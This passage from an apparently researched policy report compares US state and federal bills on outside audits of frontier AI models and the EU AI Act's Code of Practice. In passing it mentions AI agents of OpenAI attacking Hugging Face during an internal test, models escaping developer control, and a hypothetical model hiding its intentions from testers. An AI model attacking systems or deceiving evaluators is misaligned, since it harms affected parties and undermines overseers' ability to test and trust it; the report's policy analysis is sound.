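Illinois legislators had considered compulsory audits before, in HB 3506. *LawAI Research Notes II* compares that bill with Michigan's HB 4668 and reports that both had rules on the auditor's independence and access. Neither bill became law. SB 315 had been in the legislature since January 2025, according to BillTrack50, but on 19 May 2026 Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which replaced the entire text and already had the audit clause with its 2028 start date.

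The Senate passed the bill by 52 votes to 5 a few days later, according to *Illinois advances AI safety bill with new oversight requirements* (2026). The House followed by 110 to 0 on 27 May, Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) reported, about eight days after the text was filed. The version the Senate passed had a shorter definition of a frontier developer than the filed text, but the audit clause was worded the same.

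NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, which supported it, does not name TechNet among the opponents. The three groups argued that audits were premature because there were no certified auditors, settled methods or agreed safety standards. The 2028 start date partly addressed this objection. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the bill. All five Senate votes against it came from Republicans, according to the Daily Herald's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill*, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

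### What the Illinois auditor checks

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the auditor examine "compliance with the requirements of this Section", almost the same phrase as in SB 1047. But the Illinois section contains no duty to take reasonable care and no ban on releasing a dangerous model. It requires a large developer to write a safety framework on ten subjects, publish it and follow it. The developer must also publish a report with each new model and send the state regular summaries of any risk assessments of models it uses internally. An Illinois auditor therefore checks only whether the company did what it said it would do, whereas the similar wording in SB 1047 would have made a California auditor consider whether a model was acceptably safe. Heron, the invented model that met its developer's own limit but failed a tougher outside test,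 would pass an Illinois audit.

Within those limits, the developer must give the auditor all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) also lists what the auditor's report must contain, including any material departures from the requirements, an assessment of the company's internal controls, and the lead auditor's signature.

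The Illinois law lets the state see less than the auditor sees. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report and send that copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Officials who ask for the report are still entitled only to a redacted version. California's attorney general could have demanded the full text under SB 1047. The Illinois law also exempts any unredacted report in the state's possession from public-records requests, so its drafters may have expected officials to obtain one sometimes, perhaps in a lawsuit.

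If auditors check developers against their own promises, a developer that promises more can be penalized for it. Suppose one developer's framework commits it never to release a model that takes over 10 or more networks in a test, while a rival's says only that it will "consider additional safeguards where appropriate". The first developer releases a model that took over 11. Its auditor must report the breach, and the attorney general can seek a penalty. The rival releases a model that took over 15, after its managers considered more safeguards and decided against them. Its auditor has no breach to report, although the rival's model is more dangerous. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights found that developers already publish commitments this vague, such as a statement that a company "may" ask for outside expert input.

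The law partly limits this. A framework must explain how the developer defines and assesses its danger thresholds, and a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The public can therefore see when a promise is vague or when a company loosens a strict one. An auditor who reads the internal records could also discover that a company skipped its tests or misreported the results, which no outsider can reliably do now. Publicity is a stronger deterrent than the penalty, which for a first violation is at most $1 million, or 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company the audit rule covers.

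### The governor's power to veto

Opponents of SB 1047 lost every vote in the legislature, but Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. A bill needs 41 of the 80 votes in the California Assembly, so opponents would have had to turn at least eight of its 48 supporters to defeat it there. After it passed, they had to persuade only Newsom. Overriding his veto would have taken 54 Assembly votes, six more than the bill had received.

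OpenAI wrote to Governor Newsom about both California bills. Anthropic wrote to him about SB 1047, and Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the House, urged him to veto it. Jim Steyer, who founded the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, said of Newsom in 2025 that "he needs money from the tech industry". But Newsom also had his state's economy to consider, and his SB 1047 veto message noted that 32 of the world's 50 largest AI companies were in California. He might have protected an industry his state depends on so heavily without any donations or letters, in which case the lobbying made little difference to the veto.

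The veto also affected the next bill, SB 53. Wiener based it on a report that Newsom had commissioned and left out the liability provisions that had drawn most of the opposition. An observer who looked only at lobbying on SB 53 would miss this concession, because Wiener made it before the new campaign started.

New York gives its governor more room to bargain. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* explains that, by custom, legislators do not send the governor a bill until she asks for it, and she can wait until the end of the year. She can then negotiate "chapter amendments", changes that the legislature agrees to make after she signs. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about six months after it passed, and the threat of a veto gave her leverage throughout. The ban on dangerous releases was removed during the talks, which took place largely out of public view, a setting that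 suits a well-staffed lobby.

Illinois barely had this stage, because Pritzker had announced that he would sign SB 315 before the legislature sent it to him on 26 June. He signed it ten days later, and at the signing he accused Congress and the president of being "captive to special interests" that profit from a lack of regulation. He also had less to lose than Newsom, since the leading AI developers are based outside Illinois, mostly in California. The Trump administration strongly opposed state AI laws, but that may have made the decision easier for a Democratic governor.

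### Why the clause survived in Illinois

The table compares the four bills on the conditions most likely to have mattered.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit clause | Yearly from 2026, covering a legal duty of reasonable care | From 2030, covering the company's own promises | Yearly, in the bill as introduced | Yearly from 2028, covering the law and the company's own framework |
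| Industry | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz and Chamber of Progress against; Musk for; Anthropic cautiously favourable | Chamber of Progress and Consumer Technology Association against; OpenAI sought exemptions; Anthropic for, once the clause had gone | Andreessen Horowitz against; developers' views of the clause unclear | NetChoice, Computer & Communications Industry Association and Chamber of Progress against; OpenAI and Anthropic for |
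| Governor | Vetoed the bill | Signed it without the clause | Negotiated a weaker law | Promised to sign, and did |
| Recent incidents | Debate mostly about future harms | Debate mostly about future harms | Debate mostly about future harms | Anthropic had held back Mythos over cybersecurity risks |
| State frontier laws to copy | None | None | SB 53, but only after the clause had gone | SB 53 and the RAISE Act |
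| Fate of the clause | Fell with the bill | Removed before passage | Very probably removed before passage | Enacted |

OpenAI and Anthropic broke with the trade associations in Illinois, and this may have saved the clause. The associations' main objection was that nobody could yet carry out such audits, and a legislator has less reason to believe this when two of the companies that would be audited say they accept the audits. The two companies' support also meant that opponents could not claim to speak for the whole industry.

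But the votes were so lopsided that the companies probably didn't decide them. A bill needs 60 votes in the Illinois House, so SB 315 would have passed even if opposition from OpenAI and Anthropic had cost it 50 of its 110 supporters. If their support made the difference, it did so earlier, when sponsors were deciding whether to keep the clause or when Pritzker was deciding what to promise. In California, Newsom vetoed SB 1047 even though Musk and, more cautiously, Anthropic had broken with the rest of the industry over it, so a divided industry isn't enough for a bill to become law. OpenAI's position may be the one that counts, or the two companies may have to agree.

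The clause's weakness may also explain the support. By May 2026, California already required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and New York was about to. The Illinois bill required them to pay an auditor to confirm that they had done so, with penalties that are trivial for companies of their size. OpenAI may have endorsed the bill because it would cost so little, or because it expected the bill to pass and preferred to be on the winning side.

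A weak clause and a late start date cannot on their own explain the outcome in Illinois. The audit in SB 53 also covered only the company's own promises, and it would have started more than four years after the bill passed, compared with about a year and a half in Illinois, but legislators still removed it. Location is not a sufficient explanation either, because New York also dropped its audit clause and, like Illinois, is not where most leading developers are based. Any of these conditions might still have been necessary in combination with something else.

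Timing is a stronger alternative explanation for the Illinois audit clause. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic had held back Mythos and OpenAI was moving back towards supporting mandates. The attack by OpenAI's agents that July cannot have helped the clause, since it came days after Pritzker signed the bill. Illinois could also copy most of its law from two states that had already fought over the details. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a shared template to which Illinois added an audit and a few other things. Using the template meant legislators could focus on the additions. In New York, however, the template seems to have weakened the law, because Hochul's amendments brought a stronger bill down to California's level.

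Four cases cannot distinguish between these explanations. Suppose that under one theory, an audit clause has a 90% chance of survival if OpenAI and Anthropic both support it, and 10% otherwise. Under a second, it has a 90% chance in 2026 and 10% in any earlier year. The actual results, failure in the first three cases and survival in Illinois, have the same probability under both theories, 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%, so the four bills give no reason to favor either one. The same applies to any other condition that was present only in Illinois, such as a governor who promised early to sign. Adding the failed bills from Michigan and Illinois would not help much unless OpenAI and Anthropic turned out to have supported one of them.

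A more useful case would be a state that considers a similar clause in 2026 or 2027 while OpenAI opposes it, or a much stricter one with OpenAI's support. California could provide such a case. MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026) reports that Newsom signed two bills on standards for third-party audits of AI systems in September 2026. He leaves office in January 2027, so any new attempt to make yearly audits compulsory for frontier developers would go to his successor. If that attempt succeeded, the reason could be either the companies' change of position or the change of governor.

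## The contest over federal law and state powers

An AI developer that loses in several state legislatures can undo those defeats by persuading Congress to pass a law. A valid federal law overrides any state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also bar states from legislating on a subject at all. Lawyers call both preemption.

Federal preemption is especially valuable to a company that sells the same model everywhere. Building a separate, safer model for Illinois would be hard, so one strict state can change what a developer does nationwide. Opponents of audits therefore have to win in every state. If they had a hypothetical 40% chance of winning in each of five states, and the contests were independent, their chance of winning all five would be about 1%. A single attempt in Congress with only a 10% chance would be more likely to succeed.

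The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade association, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In May 2026 the association asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law, but he signed it. The association's chief economist estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. But $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that he expects from faster adoption of AI, so the estimate depends mostly on his assumption about how much state laws slow adoption.

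### Floors and ceilings

A federal floor is a minimum that states may exceed. Under a federal ceiling, states may not require more than federal law does, even if federal law requires very little.

From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. If Congress required an audit only every two years and set that as a floor, the yearly Illinois audits would continue, and a developer could probably use every second one to satisfy both laws. If Congress set it as a ceiling, Illinois could not enforce its yearly requirement, and the developer would face half as many audits.

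If Congress required two audits a year instead, a federal ceiling on state requirements would do the public little harm at first. But if the auditors later turned out to be missing something important, Illinois could not require them to run their own tests on the models and would have to wait for Congress to act.

### Displacing state laws without replacing them

Republicans in Congress first tried to block state AI laws in 2025, when they put a ten-year moratorium on them into a large budget bill. The moratorium set no federal safety standard and appointed no one to carry out testing. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That margin probably exaggerates the opposition, since senators have little reason to support a provision that is certain to fail.

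President Trump then tried something similar without Congress. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, he told the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal fund for internet access. Like the moratorium, it contained no testing standard.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that a president has no power to cancel state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes EPIC's objections to each step the administration has taken, including a Federal Trade Commission proposal of July 2026 to treat laws like Colorado's AI Act as preempted where they conflict with federal regulation. EPIC is right that the order cannot repeal anything by itself,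 but states may still back down to avoid being sued or losing money. Colorado rewrote its AI Act in May 2026, before any court had ruled on suits brought by xAI and the Justice Department, and EPIC complained that the new version dropped many safety and testing requirements. The suits may have prompted the rewrite, or legislators may have had their own doubts about the law.

In Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed a bill requiring developers of frontier models to publish safety plans and report incidents. It cleared a House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House sent the state Senate's majority leader a letter saying it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", and the bill died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). This is fairly good evidence that the White House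 influenced the outcome, because the bill had met no resistance in committee and the letter went to the person best placed to stop it.

In March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the administration wanted to stop states from regulating how companies develop AI because, it argued, development is "an inherently interstate phenomenon". States would keep general laws that protect children. Tests of an unreleased model are part of development, so the proposal would leave very little room for a state testing law.

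### Audits in exchange for preemption

The administration's order of 2 June 2026 was the first of these federal measures to include any testing. The tests are voluntary and the order rules out compulsory licensing, so it creates no federal duty that a state audit requirement could conflict with and does not protect developers from Illinois law.

Two days later, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, offered developers that protection in their 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years but left states free to regulate AI use, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). In return, large developers would have been audited twice a year by licensed independent verification organisations,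 a requirement that IAPP's *A view from DC* calls a dramatic expansion of the Illinois one. The draft would also have given the federal testing centre the legal basis it lacks, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*.

DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes the draft's definition of development as "acts performed or directed by a developer prior to its deployment". Most of what an Illinois auditor will check falls within that definition. If Congress had passed the draft at the end of 2026, the freeze would have lasted until the end of 2029, and Illinois would probably have lost its first two years of audits.

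Safety groups attacked the freeze immediately. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it would turn the existing floor of state laws into "a federal ceiling", and his group had already started an advertising campaign in Trahan's home state. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote to oppose the freeze. They expected technology companies to use the clause to challenge a wide range of state measures in court.

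On 23 July the same two representatives introduced a different bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). A new under secretary in the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks. The text published by the U.S. House of Representatives as the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has two levels of outside scrutiny:

- A large developer, which has spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years and earned more than $50 million, would hire an auditor every year to check whether it had followed its own framework.
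- A very large developer, which has spent at least $10 billion and earned more than $5 billion over the same period, would also hire a licensed verification organisation to judge whether the framework was good enough. The verifier would report at least every six months, to the government and the company at the same time.

No state law on frontier models has an outsider judge whether a model is "good enough", meaning that its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Heron, the hypothetical model that passed its developer's one-attempt test but failed a tougher outside test, would pass the yearly audit under the bill. A verifier could object to the one-attempt test and recommend a stricter one. The developer would have 14 days to describe its response, and the verifier would then have seven days to say whether it was adequate.

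The bill contains no penalty for rejecting a verifier's advice, although it requires the under secretary to write rules on when corrective action becomes compulsory. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to alert the secretary of commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model for 45 days on a preliminary finding, or for 90 days at a time on a full one. Defying a suspension could cost a company $10 million a day, and breaching the ordinary audit duties could cost it $1 million a day. A company that refused an audit for a month might therefore owe $30 million, compared with at most $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

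In exchange for its other provisions, section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. States would keep their general laws, rules on the use of AI and protections for minors. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as targets.

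Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, praised the "narrower preemption" in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases. The clause does cover fewer subjects than the June draft, but it has no end date, whereas the June freeze would have ended after three years. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that in December Fiefia was still criticising the FRONTIER Act for a three-year freeze. The July bill is worse from his point of view, since its ceiling would last until Congress removed it.

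Illinois could argue that the word "new" in the federal bill exempts the state's audit requirement, because the governor signed the Illinois law before the bill existed. Developers would answer that a sponsor's summary lists the Illinois law as a target. The outcome would matter most to companies exempt from the federal audit. For example, a frontier developer with $600 million in yearly revenue that had spent $900 million on development over three years would need an audit in Illinois but not under the federal bill. If courts applied the federal ceiling to Illinois, nobody could require that company to have an audit. The under secretary could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them, so regulation could only increase the number of exempt companies.

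*Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum site GreaterWrong, points out that the bill also drops the June draft's protections for whistleblowers. An employee could still report an incident to the under secretary, but the bill would not stop the company from firing that employee afterwards.

Safety groups probably had some influence on the July text. They had publicly objected to the breadth of the freeze, and Purser said that the sponsors had narrowed it "after substantial engagement and feedback". But developers and their associations could give feedback too, and dropping the end date is the sort of change they would have wanted, although no company published a request for it.

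### OpenAI's partial support, and two other routes

On 15 September, Chris Lehane told lawmakers at a meeting in Washington that OpenAI supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, including its independent audits. This was the first time OpenAI had backed a federal requirement for third-party assessment, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Six days earlier he had asked for mandatory national rules in general terms, so supporting parts of a specific bill was a firmer commitment. But by endorsing only parts of it, OpenAI can claim credit for accepting oversight and keep bargaining over the rest.

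Two weeks later, OpenAI and five other companies signed the White House accord, promising to work with outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, so it sets no binding standard for those auditors and cannot override state law. It let developers show support for audits while Congress was still deciding whether to require them. Companies that keep the promise would also find a federal mandate less of a burden, because they would already have an auditor.

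The American AI Security Act of 10 November, proposed by Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, has the strictest testing requirements of any of these measures. The Commerce Department would write the rules with defence and intelligence officials. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a model before its first release and after any substantial change. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to look for dangerous abilities in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological and radiological weapons. MeriTalk reports that developers would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before releasing a model, and does not mention a clause overriding state laws.

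Gottheimer says private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. His bill depends on the government having enough capacity, because a developer could release its model if the reviewers missed their deadline. An understaffed agency testing several models at once might let some through before it finished. The NSA would also examine a narrower range of dangers than the FRONTIER Act's verifiers, who would have to consider the risk of a model escaping its developer's control.

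Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had already proposed compulsory tests run by the Department of Energy in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. In July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Their bill would instead let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of a dangerous system, but it covers only systems that a company offers to others and incidents that occur outside structured testing. The attack began in an internal test of an unreleased model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), so the bill might not have applied to it.

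### Trahan's turn towards a floor

On 19 November, Trahan published a new summary of the FRONTIER Act that replaced the ceiling with what she called "floor preemption". The federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies had asked the Senate for a floor.

They deserve little of the credit, because Democrats had won both houses of Congress 16 days before Trahan's announcement. In July she needed Republican votes to pass anything in the House, and preemption was the obvious way to attract them. With a Democratic majority coming in January, she needed those votes much less. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, had also said he would reject a ceiling.

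A floor raises the legal question of which law is "more protective". The Illinois audit and the yearly federal one are nearly identical. The federal penalties are far higher, which makes the Illinois law look weaker, but it covers some companies that the federal audit would miss. A court might compare the two laws as a whole or clause by clause, and Illinois would have a better chance of keeping its audit in a clause-by-clause comparison.

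| Measure | Who sets the standard | Who tests or audits | What happens to state law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, removed July 2025 | Nobody | Nobody | Ten-year halt |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Nobody | Nobody | Lawsuits, and loss of some federal money |
| Executive order, 2 June 2026 | Federal officials | Government, if the developer agrees | Stays in force |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Federal law, applied by verifiers | Licensed private verifiers, twice a year | Three-year freeze on rules about development |
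| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Developer, above minimums set by the Commerce Department | Private auditors, plus licensed verifiers for the largest companies | Ceiling on three subjects, with no end date |
| White House accord, September 2026 | No binding standard | Auditors the companies agree to work with | Stays in force |
| American AI Security Act, November 2026 | Commerce Department, with defence and intelligence officials | NSA | No displacement reported |
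| FRONTIER Act, as Trahan summarised it in November 2026 | As in July, with additions | As in July, with additions | Floor: stricter state laws survive |

### The position in December 2026

At the start of December, no federal law required outside testing of frontier models or overrode the state laws. The FRONTIER Act had gained 11 cosponsors, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), but Trahan had not released the text of her revision. Any bill that has not passed before the new Congress meets on 3 January will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

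*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to Trahan's changes and that she might go ahead without him. The revised bill would also require audits and disclosure when a company uses AI to build better AI with little human involvement. Lieu was drafting a separate bill on testing and audits that would set its own federal floor.

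Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, which are large majorities but not enough to pass a contested law alone. Overcoming a Senate filibuster takes 60 votes, so at least four Republicans would have to join them. If President Trump vetoed the bill and every member voted on the override, it would need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, at least 31 more representatives and 11 more senators than the Democrats have. The White House has asked for a light national standard to replace state laws, but a federal floor would be stricter than that and would leave state laws in place.

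At a conference on 1 December, Fiefia doubted that Congress could pass a comprehensive AI law within a year, and EPIC's director, Alan Butler, did not expect one either. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, predicted some movement but questioned how comprehensive it would be. Their agreement is more persuasive because they have stakes on different sides of the issue. Keith also reports that Schruers wanted lawmakers to define what an audit measures before requiring one, and suggested drawing on existing international standards bodies.

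### Concession or gain?

The July bill could be seen as a concession by developers because it would give outsiders more power over the largest companies than any state has given them. Verifiers could judge whether a safety framework was adequate, and the government could suspend a model, neither of which the Illinois law provides for. States would lose the power to write audit laws, but their attorneys general could enforce the federal rules in court. Schruers's association was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted praising the bill, which would be odd if its members saw it as a good deal.

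The case for calling it a gain is that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the Illinois audit in May without getting preemption in return. A federal law that combined audits with a permanent ceiling would therefore give them something valuable while requiring little more than they had already accepted, at least on the yearly audit.

The bill would protect developers from the federal government too. No federal official, "including the President", could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except by emergency order. The secretary would have to give written reasons for an order, and the company could challenge it in court. In June the government stopped the launch of Anthropic's Fable model without any such procedure. Officials could still act on other grounds, but developers would know much better when the government could interfere.

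Preemption is worth most to a developer that expects states to become stricter. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the federal rules would cost a company $30 million a year and that existing state rules cost it $5 million. Suppose also that each year there is a 10% chance of a state rule that would delay its releases and cost it $400 million, or $40 million on average. A ceiling would save the company $45 million a year, for a net gain of $15 million after the cost of the federal rules. If the chance were 5%, the ceiling would save only $25 million and the company would lose $5 million a year. Under a floor, the company would pay the same $30 million and save at most $5 million, because a state could still pass the strict rule.

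The July bill looks like a net gain for OpenAI and Anthropic, which had already agreed to the yearly audit. A company that still opposed any compulsory audit would be making a real concession but would get a lot in return. Trahan's November version would be a concession for all developers, since they would accept the verifiers and the emergency orders and remain exposed to stricter state laws.

The election also gave developers reason to offer Congress more in 2027 for a federal ceiling on state testing rules than they would have in July. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more states, according to Lau and colleagues, so more states can now pass a strict testing law without Republican votes. However, the Democrats now drafting the House bills want a federal floor, which would let states set stricter rules.

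## External evaluation in the European Union's rules

The European Union has a binding law on advanced AI models, the AI Act of 2024, while the US Congress has not passed one. But developers still assess much of their own work under the Act, and the main requirement for outside evaluation of the most advanced models is in a voluntary code of practice.

### What the AI Act leaves to the provider

One part of the Act covers "high-risk" systems, meaning software for sensitive purposes such as screening job applicants. The provider, the company that puts such a system on the market, must first show that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 43 of the Act sets out who does the checking.

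The Act lists eight sensitive areas. In seven of them, including employment and education, the provider checks its own compliance without a notified body, which is an organisation that a national government has approved to assess products. The eighth area is biometrics, such as face recognition. There, a provider may assess itself if it has fully applied official European standards, but otherwise it needs a notified body. AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, goes through the assessment that existing product law requires.

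The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other seven areas without a new law. Before doing so, it must consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. American trade associations raised a similar concern about capacity when they opposed the Illinois audits.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The duties for the eight areas were originally due in August 2026, so they have been delayed by 16 months.

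For most of these providers, the Omnibus postponed a duty to certify themselves, so the public lost little outside testing. Biometrics is different. If the rules had started before the official standards were ready, every biometric provider would have needed a notified body. The delay gives the standards' authors time to finish, after which more of these companies may be able to assess themselves. (The Omnibus also amended Article 43, and the Commission's page still shows the earlier wording.)

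Another part of the Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning that their unusually strong capabilities could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. RGPD's *Article 55* requires the provider to "perform model evaluation" with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The provider must also reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The article does not require an outsider to do any of the testing.

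| What the rules cover | Who assesses | When the duties apply |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in seven areas, including employment | Provider | From December 2027 |
| High-risk biometric systems | Provider, if it fully applies official standards; otherwise a notified body | From December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | Whoever existing product law specifies | From August 2028 |
| General-purpose models with systemic risk, under the Act | Provider | Since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 |
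| The same models, under the Code of Practice | Provider and outside evaluators, with two exceptions | For companies that sign |

### When the Code calls for outside evaluators

The Act describes the duties of developers of general-purpose AI models only broadly, so the Commission appointed independent experts to write a code explaining how to meet them. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. A company that signs the Code can show more simply that it complies with the Act, although following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance.

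The chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation. Before putting a model on the market, the company must assess these risks itself and have qualified outside evaluators test the model. It must give the evaluators adequate access, including, where appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards. It must also give them enough time, and the chapter suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. The company may not store or analyse what happens in the evaluators' test runs without their permission.

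The developer of Heron, the hypothetical model that was allowed only one attempt at each network, would struggle to defend that test under the Code, which requires testers to get at least as much out of a model as a realistic attacker could. But the developer would still write the criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, so a worse result from the outside evaluator would not by itself stop the release. The developer would have to justify those criteria and show them unredacted to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

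A signatory does not need outside evaluators if its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin or minor gains that do not materially raise the risk. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for the model to cause harm, and know of no difference in its design or safeguards that could materially raise the risk. The earlier model must have completed the Code's full process or been on the market before July 2025. In either case, the developer must know enough about it and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

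This exception is sensible for a cheaper version of an existing model. It should rarely cover a new flagship, because companies build those to score higher. The exception is weak because the developer judges whether the models are similar. If a new model matched the old one on every benchmark but had become better at hiding its intentions from testers, the developer might be unaware of an important difference that an outside evaluator could have found.

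A signatory can also go ahead without external evaluators if it fails to find qualified ones. It must have started looking early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. A shortage of evaluators could otherwise hold up every advanced model in Europe, but the exception shifts the burden to the public by allowing releases with less evidence about their safety.

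The requirement has also served as a point of comparison for companies that did not sign the code. *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a safety group, compares it with the practices of eight developers, including Meta and three Chinese companies. Signatories must also publish summaries of their risk assessments. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* calls this a significant improvement on current practice.

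### How the requirement changed between drafts

The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The first would have had companies ensure "sufficient" independent testing before deployment, by the AI Office or suitable private evaluators. The drafters did not define "sufficient", and they asked readers when outside testing would be appropriate and who would be qualified to do it. The final Code is firmer on both points. It requires outside evaluation unless one of the two exceptions applies, and it lists the qualifications evaluators need.

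The rules on similar models became more generous to developers. In the first draft, knowledge of a very similar model could reduce the depth of an evaluation, but in the final Code similarity can remove the need for outside evaluators. The definition of similarity also changed. Under the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), two models were similar if they matched so closely that most AI safety researchers would expect a very similar risk profile, and a developer in doubt could ask the AI Office. The final definition relies on benchmark scores, which are easier to check, and on the developer's own knowledge of other differences.

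The second draft also proposed numerical targets, such as requiring companies to reproduce half of the evaluations they relied on for the highest level of risk. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped all such targets. Signatories must still make their evaluations reproducible, but without a number it is harder for critics to show that a company has done too little.

The first draft also told companies to state when a decision to deploy would need input or authorisation from outsiders, such as the AI Office. The final version drops the mention of authorisation and has companies state whether outside input influences the decision, and how. A company could therefore answer that outside input has no influence.

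### Lobbying in Brussels

OpenAI was lobbying on the Act well before anyone drafted the Code. In September 2022, it sent European officials a paper arguing that GPT-3, one of its early general-purpose models, was not in itself a high-risk system. Time magazine published the paper in June 2023. The final Act deals with general-purpose models separately, as OpenAI would have wanted, but it also requires OpenAI to evaluate its most advanced models, which the Commission's original 2021 proposal did not. The paper is good evidence of what OpenAI asked for, but weaker evidence that its request determined the structure of the law.

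Developers had their own workshops while the experts wrote the Code. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening meeting in September 2024, and four working groups were each due to meet three times. The model providers had a separate workshop on 23 October, and more followed. The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) lists the provider workshops, along with the working groups, as sources of the views reflected in the drafts.

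A smaller meeting gives each participant more time. In a hypothetical two-hour meeting, 20 companies could speak for six minutes each, while 1,000 participants would get about seven seconds each. Several long drafts also favour organisations with enough staff to comment on all of them, which is a mild form of information capture. However, the developers would have to follow the Code and knew things about testing that the drafters needed to learn. Civil society groups also took part in the process, so the workshops are evidence of unequal access but do not establish that the companies got their way.

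The ideas behind both exceptions were already in the first draft, where the drafters mentioned similar models and asked how to allow for the immaturity of the evaluation industry. Nobody outside had yet been able to comment on a published text, though the first provider workshop had taken place three weeks before the draft. Later lobbying may have helped to turn these ideas into exemptions, or the drafters may have done so themselves to make the requirement workable. In a statement carried by artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the drafters mention "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints but do not say who wanted which change.

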